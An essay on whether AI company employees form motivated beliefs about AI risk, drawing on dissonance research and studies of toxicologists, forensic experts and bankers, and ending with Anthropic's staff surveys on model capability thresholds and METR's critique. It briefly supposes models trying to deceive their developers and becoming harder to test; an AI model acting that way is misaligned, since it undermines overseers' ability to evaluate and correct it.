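A famous case study now looks doubtful as well. In 1954 Dorothy Martin predicted an apocalyptic flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger and two colleagues, described how the group became more committed after the flood failed to arrive and began looking for converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues instead that Martin took back her prediction, that the group broke up and that its attempts to recruit people ended.

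The safest conclusion from the replication is that people who have to come up with reasons for a view may persuade themselves of it, even if they feel no discomfort and had no choice about the task. Someone at an AI company who spends weeks assembling the case that a model is safe could become more convinced of it, even if they never doubted their employer. By the same logic, a coworker who spends those weeks looking for ways the model could cause harm might end up too worried. However, the effect was small, and Vaidis and colleagues measured it straight after students had spent at most five minutes writing. It could be larger after weeks of work, or disappear once coworkers raise objections.

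### Choosing a comfortable belief

Information can make a person worse off, because beliefs can be unpleasant in themselves. Standard economics rules this out by assuming that people care only about what happens to them and can always ignore information. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled the effect of unpleasant beliefs in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), in which workers in hazardous jobs come to believe that the job is safe. In Yang's (2025) summary of the result, people who choose high-risk industries gradually become desensitised to the dangers and care less about safety regulations. An essay on Econlib describes the model as one in which fully rational people deliberately choose to be irrational.

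The following illustration is far simpler than their model. A worker has evidence that a risk is p but can settle on any belief b. Each percentage point of believed risk causes discomfort c, and mistakes become more costly as the belief moves away from the evidence, at a rate set by k. The worker chooses b to minimise

cb + k(p − b)²/2.

The derivative with respect to b is c − k(p − b). Setting it to zero gives

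b = p − c/k.

If p is 10% and c/k is 4 percentage points, the worker believes the risk is 6%. If k halves, so that the penalty for being wrong is half as large, c/k doubles to 8 points and the worker's estimate falls to 2%.

To see why the worker stops at 6%, let c be 4 and k be 1. Each percentage point the worker takes off the 10% estimate reduces discomfort by 4 units. The first point adds only 0.5 units of loss from error, the second 1.5, the third 2.5 and the fourth 3.5. A fifth would add 4.5 units, more than the discomfort it would relieve. Everyone in this model does some wishful thinking because the first small reduction in the estimate adds almost no loss from error.

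The result depends on how much an error harms the worker, which may be far less than it harms the world. A single employee's opinion rarely decides whether a company releases a model, so a researcher who underestimates the danger may never suffer for the mistake, even if other people do. The value of k is higher for beliefs that will soon be tested. If an engineer claims that a model can't find security flaws and a colleague's test next week shows that it can, she will be embarrassed. No comparable test exists for the risk of extinction over twenty years, or for whether her employer makes the world safer. The illustration therefore predicts more wishful thinking about those questions than about what a model can do today.

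A fixed shift of 4 points makes no sense for very small risks, such as Ana's 0.01% estimate for next month's release. More plausibly, people shrink a risk by a proportion. If discomfort and error depend on the logarithms of b and p, the formula becomes b = p × e^(−c/k). A value of c/k that turns 10% into 6% also turns 0.01% into 0.006%. Halving k would lower the two beliefs to 3.6% and 0.0036%. An outsider would struggle to notice the difference in the smaller risk, but it could still determine whether a model falls above or below a company's limit.

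Commitment to an employer could lower a risk estimate even though people can't simply decide what to believe, because they have some control over what they pay attention to and remember. If Ana knew that her evidence supported 10%, she would believe 10%. But an engineer can read the reassuring test results closely and skim the alarming ones, or treat a bad result as a fault in the test, without deciding to fool herself.

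### When denial spreads

In *Groupthink* (2013), Princeton economist Roland Bénabou modeled how denial spreads through a group. People in his model feel hope or dread now about what they expect later, and they choose how to interpret and recall public news about their future. He found that denial spreads when it harms other members of the group and is self-limiting when it benefits them, which he calls the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

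It works because other people's denial changes how bad the truth is. Suppose a team receives a worrying test result, and each member can either face it or explain it away. Explaining it away costs a person 5 units, through the mistakes it will lead them to make. Facing it costs 1 unit of dread for each percentage point of expected disaster. If the rest of the team face the result, they will fix most of the problem and the risk will be 2%, so facing it costs 2 units and is the cheaper choice. If the rest of the team explain it away, the project will go ahead unchanged with a risk of 10%. Facing the result then costs 10 units, and explaining it away is cheaper. Two teams with the same evidence and equally sensible members could therefore settle on opposite views, and neither would have a member who wanted to switch. (These numbers are invented and the model is much richer.)

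If colleagues' overconfidence keeps them working on a difficult safety method that ends up protecting everyone, their denial makes the future better. The truth is then easier to face, so other people have less reason to deny it.

A catastrophe caused by an AI company's own model would harm its staff along with everyone else, so the condition for denial to spread seems to hold at these companies. The effect should also depend on the company's leaders. Bénabou found that subordinates in hierarchical organisations take on both realism and denial from the people above them. Anthropic's leaders talk openly about the chance of human extinction, which by this reasoning would help their staff face it too. But they also believe in the company, and their staff could pick up that belief just as easily.

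Groups in the model can also fall into collective fatalism, in which everyone concludes that nothing they do will help. Organisations face a difficult choice about dissent, since a critic who breaks up harmful groupthink may also damage morale that the group needs.

In slides accompanying the paper, Bénabou gives real examples of wishful thinking, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, which investigators blamed on NASA's "strong cultural bias" and "optimistic organizational thinking". Such cases are suggestive, but people choose them with hindsight. Equally optimistic organisations that avoid disaster never face an investigation, so the examples can't show how often such optimism leads to one.

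### Six ways to relieve the conflict

An AI company employee who feels uneasy about helping to build something dangerous can feel better in several ways, most of which don't involve lowering a risk estimate.

| What the employee does | Why it helps | What happens to their risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers their overall AI risk | The whole technology seems less dangerous | The overall estimate falls |
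| Lowers their own-model risk | The danger seems to come from other companies | The own-model estimate falls, while the overall estimate can stay high |
| Raises their strategy belief | The work seems to reduce the danger | Both estimates can stay the same |
| Decides that the technology is inevitable | Refusing seems pointless | Both can stay the same |
| Speaks out | They are acting on what they believe | Both can stay the same |
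| Leaves | They no longer do the work | Their own estimates can stay the same, but the average among staff may change |

Which of these comes easiest probably depends on the company. At a product-focused company where few colleagues talk about extinction, an employee can let their overall estimate drift down without anybody noticing. At a safety-focused company, the same drift would put them at odds with their colleagues and undermine their reason for taking the job. It would be easier to keep believing that AI is dangerous and make an exception for their own employer. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives a similar example of a man who is troubled by eating meat and convinces himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals.

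A belief in inevitability is easier to hold than the strategy belief, because the employee doesn't have to think their company is better than any other. It suits people at every AI company equally well, and it is close to the fatalism in Bénabou's model. The belief is comforting, but that doesn't make it false, and it may be correct. Whether powerful AI is inevitable depends on chips, money and politics.

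Employees who have publicly warned that their industry is dangerous may be less inclined to resign, because they no longer have to feel that they are hiding what they think. Speaking out could also make them more inclined to resign, because they will find it harder to explain to friends why they still work there. Among the people who have warned about Anthropic, Coxon left and Hubinger stayed.

Dissonance theory is hard to test because it allows so many possible responses. It can explain a fall in an employee's risk estimate, but it can also explain an unchanged estimate by assuming that the employee relieved the conflict in some other way. Sleegers and colleagues make a similar complaint about attempts to explain their own result, because each additional way to reduce dissonance makes the theory harder to refute. A fair test at an AI company would have to specify in advance which belief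 will change, for which employees and in which direction.

### Where the optimism would fall

Someone with a firm strategy belief may feel very little conflict. "The world is safer because I do this" is a strong justification, so C in Festinger's ratio is large and dissonance is low, however dangerous AI seems. They can leave their overall risk estimate unchanged, but they have to protect the strategy belief.

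Ana puts the overall risk at 15%, including five percentage points from her employer, and thinks it would be 17% if her employer closed. She therefore believes the company removes seven points of risk by making others safer and adds five of its own. News that it removes less or adds more would threaten her view that the company reduces risk overall.

Suppose she learns that other developers' systems are much more dangerous than she thought, which adds ten points to the risk whether or not her employer exists. The risk is now 25% with her employer and 27% without it. This is terrible news, but her job looks as worthwhile as before. Suppose instead that she gets milder news, that her own employer's future models are likely to add eight points of risk rather than five. The risk is then 18% with her employer and 17% without it, so by her own estimate she is making the world more dangerous.

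She can accept this and think about leaving, find fault with the evidence and go back to five points, or decide that the company prevents more than eight points of risk rather than seven. The last two conclusions would be hard to check, so this is where her commitment to the company could most easily bias her beliefs. If it did, Ana would readily accept alarming news about AI in general but look much harder for flaws in alarming news about her own company.

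Ana's risk estimate for next month's release could double from 0.01% to 0.02% without noticeably changing any of these totals, so it has little direct effect on the strategy belief. But staff may also treat a current model as a sign of how careful the company is. If Ana's colleagues released the model despite knowing it had a serious flaw, she might well raise the five points to eight, which gives her a reason to hope that the flaw isn't serious.

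Safety staff may also be pulled the other way, toward a higher estimate of overall AI risk. Their work is more meaningful if the danger is great, and someone who gave up another career because of the danger wouldn't want to learn that it was imaginary. A negative c in the belief-choice formula represents this case, in which each extra point of believed risk is a comfort. With p at 10% and c/k at −2 points, b is 12%. The same researcher could have a negative c for AI in general and a positive c for their employer's models, and would then overestimate the first risk and underestimate the second.

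One would therefore expect a motivated employee at a safety-focused company to have high concern about AI but low concern about the company's own models. Hubinger's two estimates fit this pattern, but they would also fit an employee who is right on both counts or who held both views before joining.

### Carlsmith on joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith (not Festinger's co-author) described these pressures in the post announcing his move to Anthropic, and listed ways in which working there might distort what he said and believed. He expected the company to be a very specific and perhaps "echo-chamber-y" environment, and he thought people were easily influenced by those around them.

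He took several precautions. He had already published many of his core views about AI, and he planned to stay in touch with people who saw the subject differently. He and Anthropic agreed that the company would have to approve his public writing about his work there, but that he could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. If the job kept him from writing as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

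He went on record with a double-digit probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future. He thought his new employer itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and he wanted everyone who chose to work there to face this. He also thought he was considerably more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee.

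Even so, he held the strategy belief weakly. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he was less sure than he would have liked that the company did more good than harm. He also said that the company's overall effect wasn't decisive for him, since his own work might be worthwhile even at a company that was harmful overall. He therefore has less need than Ana to protect the strategy belief. His case shows that a person can take a job at a safety-focused company without first persuading themselves that the company is safe. He wrote the post before he started, so it isn't evidence of how working there affects people.

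Carlsmith told the commenter who had questioned his shares that the conflict of interest was real and could bias safety evaluations. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it, partly so he could donate and partly for his own freedom and security. He also noted that refusing shares wouldn't remove the conflict, because an employee may also keep quiet to protect a salary.

An Anthropic employee in the discussion had pledged half of his shares to charity and doubted that their value affected his judgement much. He thought he was more biased by his social environment, his stable and prestigious job, the pleasure of being in the know and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings. Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. Giving shares away also doesn't fully solve the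 problem, because someone who intends to donate a fortune to good causes still has an admirable reason to want the company to succeed.

Carlsmith would not promise that his views would never move closer to those of Anthropic's other staff, because he didn't think he had strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions. This seems right, since some of what he learns there may be both reassuring and true, and resolving never to be reassured would only bias him in the other direction. But a motivated conclusion feels like an honest one to the person who reaches it, so Carlsmith's future confidence won't show whether his new views are motivated. It would help to know what evidence changed his mind and whether it also persuaded people who don't work at Anthropic. Some of that evidence may be confidential, in which case outsiders could compare his new views with those in the post but couldn't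 check his reasons for changing them.

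## Selection or influence: evidence from other professions

Carlsmith's post shows what he believed before he started at Anthropic, but hardly anyone else at an AI company has left such a record. For most staff, outsiders can find out only what they think now, after months or years in the job.

### Splitting the gap

Separating selection from influence takes three averages. Let P be the average estimate of some risk among qualified people in general, J the average among people who join a company on the day they start, and S the average among those same people some time later. Then

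S − P = (J − P) + (S − J).

The first bracket is selection and the second is influence, which is part information and part motivation.

Suppose qualified people put the risk at 12% on average, joiners put it at 15% on their first day, and the same joiners put it at 11% two years later. Selection contributed +3 points and influence −4. Someone who surveyed the staff only at the two-year point would find a gap of −1 point and might conclude that the company hires people with typical views and hardly changes them.

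The 4-point fall may be nothing to worry about if the staff saw test results that justified all of it. But the results might have justified a fall of only 1 point, with the other 3 due to wishful thinking. They might even have justified a rise of 2 points, in which case the effect of motivation was a 6-point fall. The three averages are the same in each case.

News that everybody reads can also change staff members' views, which complicates the calculation. Suppose the general average fell from 14% to 12% over the same two years. Joiners then started only 1 point above the average, and they would probably have lost 2 of their 4 points anyway. The selection effect is therefore +1 point, and the influence effect is −2 points. To separate these effects from the general trend, a good study follows a comparison group as well as the staff.

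Few studies of any profession measure all of this. Studies of the jobs most like those at AI companies tend to compare only S with P, and the experiments that isolate influence last hours or days.

### Toxicologists and animal tests

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology on questions such as whether a chemical that gives rats tumours would harm people. In a shorter version with the same title, Neil (formerly Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic reported that, among the 170 toxicologists surveyed, those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

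Industry toxicologists differed most from their academic and government colleagues on whether evidence of harm in animals applies to humans. Only 22% of them agreed that if a study finds a chemical causes cancer in animals, one can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans, compared with 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government employees. These percentages come from *Intuitive Toxicology II*, for which Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada in 1993 and got 150 replies. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) then reported 312 replies from Britain.

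Both repeats also included a more general question about whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. Comparing the two answers shows how much each group's trust in animal tests depends on the results.

| Survey and employer | Animal reactions predict human ones | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, industry | 68.2% | 42.1% | −26.1 points |
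| Canada, universities | 71.7% | 58.3% | −13.4 points |
| Canada, government | 68.4% | 56.4% | −12.0 points |
| Britain, industry | 51.7% | 29.7% | −22.0 points |
| Britain, universities | 36.9% | 39.3% | +2.4 points |
| Britain, government | 50.0% | 35.2% | −14.8 points |

In Canada, industry toxicologists trusted animal tests about as much as anyone else did, and in Britain they trusted them more than academics did, but this changed when a test found cancer. The change looks very much like motivated reasoning, since a company that sells chemicals would prefer its toxicologists to doubt those results in particular.

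The difference may also have an innocent explanation. Most toxicologists think animal studies exaggerate cancer risks, and 85.5% of the British ones agreed that some effects occur only at high doses. People who test products for a living may have seen more false alarms of this kind. British government toxicologists, who had no commercial interest in chemicals, were also much less confident when the result was cancer. They had more experience of risk assessment than the academics, which suggests that some of the difference comes from the work rather than the employer's interests.

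Selection probably contributes as well. British academics were much more likely than industry staff to rate suntanning and alcoholic drinks as moderate or high risks. A chemical company has little obvious reason to care what its toxicologists think about suntanning, so this part of the gap more likely reflects a general attitude to risk that people already had when they joined. Women rated most hazards higher than men did, and they made up 38.1% of the academics but 22.9% of the industry staff. But even if women were 20 points more likely than men to accept the animal evidence on cancer, the difference in sex ratio would explain only 3 points of the 9.6-point gap on that question between British academics and industry staff.

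The size of the gap is uncertain. The Canadian survey had between 37 and 60 respondents from each type of employer, and even with 60 in both groups, the margin of error on the 16-point difference between industry and universities would be about 18 points. Fewer than four in ten members replied in either country. But the difference was in the same direction in all three surveys, and Slovic and colleagues concluded that employer effects were real, while warning that they couldn't separate the causes.

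These toxicologists resemble AI staff in that they chose their employers, many had worked in the field for more than a decade, and they had to infer a danger to people from indirect evidence. The surveys make it plausible that a similar gap exists between AI company staff and academics, especially in how each group treats an alarming test result, but they don't show what would cause it.

### Scientists on nuclear waste and radiation

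Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, found a comparable divide among 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those at universities or in state and local government tended to see greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked as business consultants or at federal organisations and private research laboratories. Life scientists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the differences between employers remained after allowing for field.

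Controlling for field accounts for selection that arises because some employers hire more biologists than others, but not for selection within a field, as when a physicist turns down a job at a nuclear laboratory because she thinks the work is dangerous and a less worried classmate takes it. The differences were statistically significant, but with a thousand respondents they could still be small. If half worked for each type of employer, a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation would be significant.

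Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues seem to have described the same sample two years earlier in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. They had surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, along with ordinary households. Among the scientists, 43% saw slight or no risk in permanently storing nuclear waste, compared with 14% of the public. A nuclear engineer might therefore look strikingly relaxed compared with the public while holding an ordinary view for a scientist. Comparing AI company staff with the public could likewise make a view that most AI researchers share look like a product of the company.

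People can belong to an organisation without being paid by it. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, compared 872 scientists and engineers at four US national laboratories with 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has campaigned on nuclear safety since 1969. When asked about the effect of very low doses of radiation, 70.2% of the laboratory staff thought it most likely that there is a threshold below which radiation does minimal harm, compared with 47.7% of the Union's members.

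The Union's members didn't depend on it for a living, so the difference between them and the laboratory staff can't come entirely from both groups being paid. Barke and colleagues expected such differences to reflect a combination of selection, peer influence and perhaps the organisation's interests.

Beliefs about radiation can also be partly checked against evidence, which is not possible for beliefs about extinction from AI. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence had strengthened the case for a model in which harm is proportional to dose, with no threshold. If the committee was correct, the most popular answer in both groups was too reassuring, and the laboratory staff favoured it more.

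People who believed the risk was low didn't always recommend lax standards. When Barke and colleagues asked which model regulators should assume in setting safety standards, about half of each group picked a more cautious model than the one they thought was true, and fewer than 1% picked a less cautious one. An AI company employee who thinks catastrophe is unlikely might likewise want safeguards designed for a higher probability than their own estimate, and a survey that collected only probability estimates would miss this.

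### Forensic experts who thought they had a client

American courts often ask psychologists and psychiatrists how likely a sex offender is to reoffend. Experts for the prosecution tend to give higher risk scores than experts for the defence, but lawyers look for experts they think will support their case. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that this makes it impossible to tell from real trials whether the experts are biased. The same difficulty arises at an AI company that hires people who already think well of it.

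Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues got round the problem of selection by deceiving the experts they studied. They offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop in exchange for some paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. The experts came back weeks later, met a real lawyer and scored offenders' files. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports that 108 experts did the scoring. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. They were assigned to a side at random, according to a 2014 conference abstract from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, and all of them received the same four files.

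Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reported a difference of about three points on a psychopathy checklist that runs from 0 to 40. The standardised effects ranged up to 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. The two groups' scores therefore overlapped considerably, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* stresses that not every expert showed the effect.

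Selection can't explain this, because the experts didn't choose their side. Better information can't explain it either, since both groups had the same files, although the lawyer talked to each expert for about 15 minutes and may have influenced how they read them. That leaves the worrying kind of influence, produced here by one conversation and $400. Every expert had a client, however, so the experiment can't show whether the prosecution's experts went too high, the defence's went too low, or both.

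Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* notes that the effect was stronger on the psychopathy checklist, which relies on clinical judgement, than on the Static-99R, a more structured scale. By analogy, staff at an AI company would have little room for bias when reporting whether a model completed a hacking task, but a lot when judging whether it would ever try to deceive its developers.

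A structured score still leaves room for bias in how people report it, though. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of practising evaluators. Those who worked for the defence preferred to give reoffending rates over five years, while those who worked for the prosecution preferred ten. Each group also favoured the comparison group that suited its side, and defence evaluators were keener to mention statistical uncertainty. The survey did not randomly assign evaluators to sides, so lawyers may have hired people who already reported scores in ways that helped their case. All of these choices have equivalents in AI, such as whether to state a risk per month or per decade, and which rival's model to use as the benchmark.

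A later experiment by McAuliff and Arter varied both the side and the quality of the evidence. They asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old who was supposedly a victim of abuse. Some experts saw highly suggestive questioning, and others saw better questioning. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* gives the conclusion in its title. This finding is uncomfortable for AI companies because Anthropic has warned investors that its models may be getting harder to test.

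Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores so they could see how they compared, and participants still didn't think they had been biased themselves. The Anthropic employee who doubted that his shares affected his judgement much could be mistaken in the same way.

How large the effect would be among AI staff is partly guesswork. It could be larger, because the forensic experts had a temporary client whom they would never meet again, while an AI researcher has colleagues, a career and perhaps a fortune in shares. It could also be smaller, because the researcher can run another test when a result is unclear, while the experts could only reread the file. Courts also have a remedy that companies mostly lack, since a judge who hears one expert for each side at least knows that the truth may lie between them. A company deciding whether to release a model usually hears only from its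 own employees.

### Debaters who drew a side

A high score doesn't necessarily show what an expert believed, since some of Murrie's experts might have known they were exaggerating for the client. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), the economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele tested for real changes in belief at international debating competitions, where each debater defends a randomly assigned side of a motion.

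Schwardmann and his co-authors asked debaters factual questions related to the motion and paid them for accuracy, so debaters could expect to lose money by exaggerating in favour of their own side. Their answers still favoured the side they had drawn, and they were more confident that their position was the better one. Neither a tenfold increase in the payment for accuracy nor an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side removed the bias. The effects were smaller than in earlier laboratory experiments, perhaps because experienced debaters are used to arguing for things they don't believe.

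The debate findings are the cleanest evidence that people come to believe what their role requires them to argue, because the debaters had no employer to protect, owned no shares, and would defend a different position in the next round. The findings also fit the large dissonance replication, in which writing an essay was enough to shift students' views.

The debating experiment is most relevant to the AI company staff who write the case for releasing a model. If an hour of opposing arguments didn't correct the debaters, an internal review meeting may not correct these staff either. But most AI staff never have to argue in public that their employer's model is safe, and the experiment provides little evidence about what happens over years.

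### What people do with their own money

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later suspected that the bankers had known house prices would collapse and sold the securities anyway. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), the economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested this by looking at the bankers' own homes.

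"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" compared the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in the securitisation business with those of 400 financial analysts who followed other industries and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. A manager who realised in 2004 to 2006 that a crash was coming should have sold a house, or at least put off buying a bigger one. On average the managers did neither, and some groups were especially aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing.

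Most of them seem to have believed what they were selling, but this doesn't show where the belief came from. People who expected house prices to rise may have been more likely to go into securitisation, and people who worked in it may have talked themselves into expecting a rise. A sincere belief can still be motivated, since someone who has persuaded himself that prices will rise will buy a house as readily as someone with good evidence.

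The managers also worked closer to the mortgage market than almost anybody and had much of their own money at stake, but neither protected them. AI staff likewise work with their employer's models daily and would die in a catastrophe too, but the managers' case suggests that this doesn't guarantee they are right about the models. For years, rising house prices seemed to prove the managers right, much as each uneventful release may reassure the staff of an AI company.

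The same test would be harder to run on AI staff. Buying a house is a direct bet on house prices, but no investment pays out after human extinction, so people who expect extinction can't bet on it. They might stop saving for retirement, but so might people who expect AI to make everyone rich. Selling shares isn't clear evidence of doubt either, because financial advisers tell employees with most of their wealth in one company to sell some. Private choices are more informative about ordinary risks. If engineers call a model safe but won't let it run unsupervised on their own computers, with access to their email and bank accounts, it is reasonable to ask what they mean by "safe".

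### Studies an AI company could run

An AI company could learn more about its own staff than any of these studies can show, and fairly cheaply. The most useful step would be to record people's estimates before they join. An outside organisation could ask everyone who receives a job offer for their estimates of overall AI risk and of the danger from a named model the company has already released, and for their strategy belief. It would keep the answers from the company, since candidates might otherwise write what they think a future manager wants to read. It would ask the same people again after one year and after two.

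People who turn the offer down are an obvious comparison group, because they read the same news. If joiners fall from 15% to 11% while refusers fall from 13% to 11%, working at the company accounts for about 2 of the 4 points. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points, is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of individual changes. If σ is 10 points and δ is 4, that comes to 98 joiners and 98 refusers. Large AI companies hire that many people quickly, but refusers are scarce. SignalFire put Anthropic's offer acceptance rate at 95%, so finding 98 of them would take nearly 2,000 offers.

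Candidates whom the company narrowly rejected would be easier to find and make a better comparison. Interview scores are noisy, so those who just pass and those who just fail are probably much alike, and who gets hired is partly random, as in an experiment with random assignment. Rejection might sour a candidate's opinion of the company, which would distort answers about strategy belief more than answers about AI in general. Some rejected candidates will also join a rival, which the study would have to track.

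Tracking the people who leave matters just as much, since departures alone can lower the average. Suppose 100 people join with an average estimate of 15%, and 20 of them, who averaged 27% on entry, resign within two years. The 80 who stay averaged 12% when they joined. If they now average 11%, the job has lowered their estimates by 1 point, and departures account for the other 3 points of the fall from 15%.

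Former employees can also help to separate information from motivation. They still know what they saw, but have less reason to think well of the company. If people's estimates fall from 15% to 11% while they work there and rise back to 14% a year after they leave, without any relevant news, then motivation probably caused most of the fall. The question would have to be about models that existed when they left, because they no longer see the new ones. People who resigned in protest have a motive to remember the company as dangerous, and people who kept their shares still have money at stake. The most informative former employees would be those who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city, and had already sold their shares.

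A company could use Murrie's method to test directly whether staff favour their employer's models. Researchers would take the safety test results for one model, remove anything that identifies it, and randomly label the results as coming from company A or company B. Staff at both companies would then rate the model's danger from 0 to 10.

| Raters | Label says company A | Label says company B |
|---|---|---|
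| Staff of company A | 3 | 5 |
| Staff of company B | 4 | 4 |

Company A's staff rate the model 2 points safer under their own employer's name than under Company B's. Company B's staff rate it the same under either name. Averaged over both groups, the model is rated 1 point safer with A's label, perhaps because A has a reputation for care. After allowing for that, the staff of each company rate a model 1 point safer when they think it is their own, so B's staff are biased too. Nobody in the study has better information than anybody else, so this 1-point difference can only come from what the name leads them to expect or want.

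Staff may recognise their own company's model from its writing, so the file should contain scores and summaries rather than transcripts, and raters should say at the end which company they think built the model. Raters should also know beforehand that some labels may be false. This will make them trust the labels less and probably shrink the effect, but secretly deceiving safety staff would create a new problem for the company.

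None of these designs can show whether anyone's estimate of extinction risk is correct. Researchers could partly measure accuracy by asking staff and outsiders to predict things that will soon be known, such as whether an outside tester will find a way around a model's safeguards within a month. If staff were well calibrated about rivals' models but too optimistic about their own, the company would know which way to adjust the staff's other estimates, though not by how much.

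## What staff conclude about their own company's models

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of a junior AI researcher. This mattered because a model that can do AI research might speed up the development of its successors until nobody can check them properly. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, set the threshold at the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...".

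Companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model now passed most of the automated tests meant to show it was below the threshold, so those tests were no longer useful. Anthropic based its decision about whether the model had reached the threshold "primarily" on a survey of 16 employees.

### The staff surveys

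Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether, if colleagues spent three months improving the model's tools and scaffolding (the software that organises its work), there was a better than 50% chance that the model could then replace an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. But it acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about it.

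Eleven of the 16 participants thought the model was unlikely to replace a junior researcher, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do so. Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help or saying it had barely sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five. By its account, each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could replace a junior researcher.

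That figure was wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews companies' risk assessments, learned from Anthropic that one of the five had not directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them as a no. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the published report.

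METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version that assumes the correction, describes the remaining problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who each put it at 1%. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs to the decision, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought both might nudge people towards a reassuring answer.

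Sample size matters too, though METR considered it a minor issue. If the 16 had been a random sample and every one of them had really said no, the share of all technical staff who would say yes could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 17%,

at the usual 95% confidence level.

Following up only with the people who gave alarming answers can distort a result even when everyone is honest. Suppose 20 of 100 employees think a model has crossed a threshold, but one person in ten misreads the question and answers the opposite of what they think. Then 18 of the 20 say yes, along with 8 of the other 80. If the company talks only to those 26 and clears up the misunderstandings, it ends up with 18, because it misses the two who meant yes but said no. If a third of the 18 also back down when a colleague questions their answer, the company reports 12. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up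 conversations. Nothing in them suggested strong pressure, but METR noted that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

Anthropic had less incentive than it seems to conclude that its model had not crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to have a certain level of security, which it already had, and to publish a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. It decided to write such a report anyway. It also called its conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold.

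Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under existing safeguards but wrote "Yikes" about the use of an employee survey. He also thought every other company's system was worse.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in April with 18 employees, for Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
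| Said the model could already replace a junior researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Said it might after three months of improvements | 3 (likely) | 4 (a 50% chance) |
| Total as a share of staff surveyed | 31% | 28% |
| Anthropic's follow-up | All five of these people | None |

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported the answers unadjusted but suspected that "those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had before. They might have, although a dialogue with all 18 employees could also have raised someone's estimate. Even if the other 13 thought replacement impossible, the average probability among the 18 would be about (100 + 4 × 50) / 18, or 17%.

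Mythos Preview was a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic placed its gains above the previous trend. Yet a slightly smaller share of surveyed staff thought it could replace a junior colleague. So few people were surveyed that the difference could be chance, or staff may have come to expect more of a junior researcher after seeing how much of the old job a model could do. Either way, such surveys are a poor way to detect that one model is more dangerous than the last.

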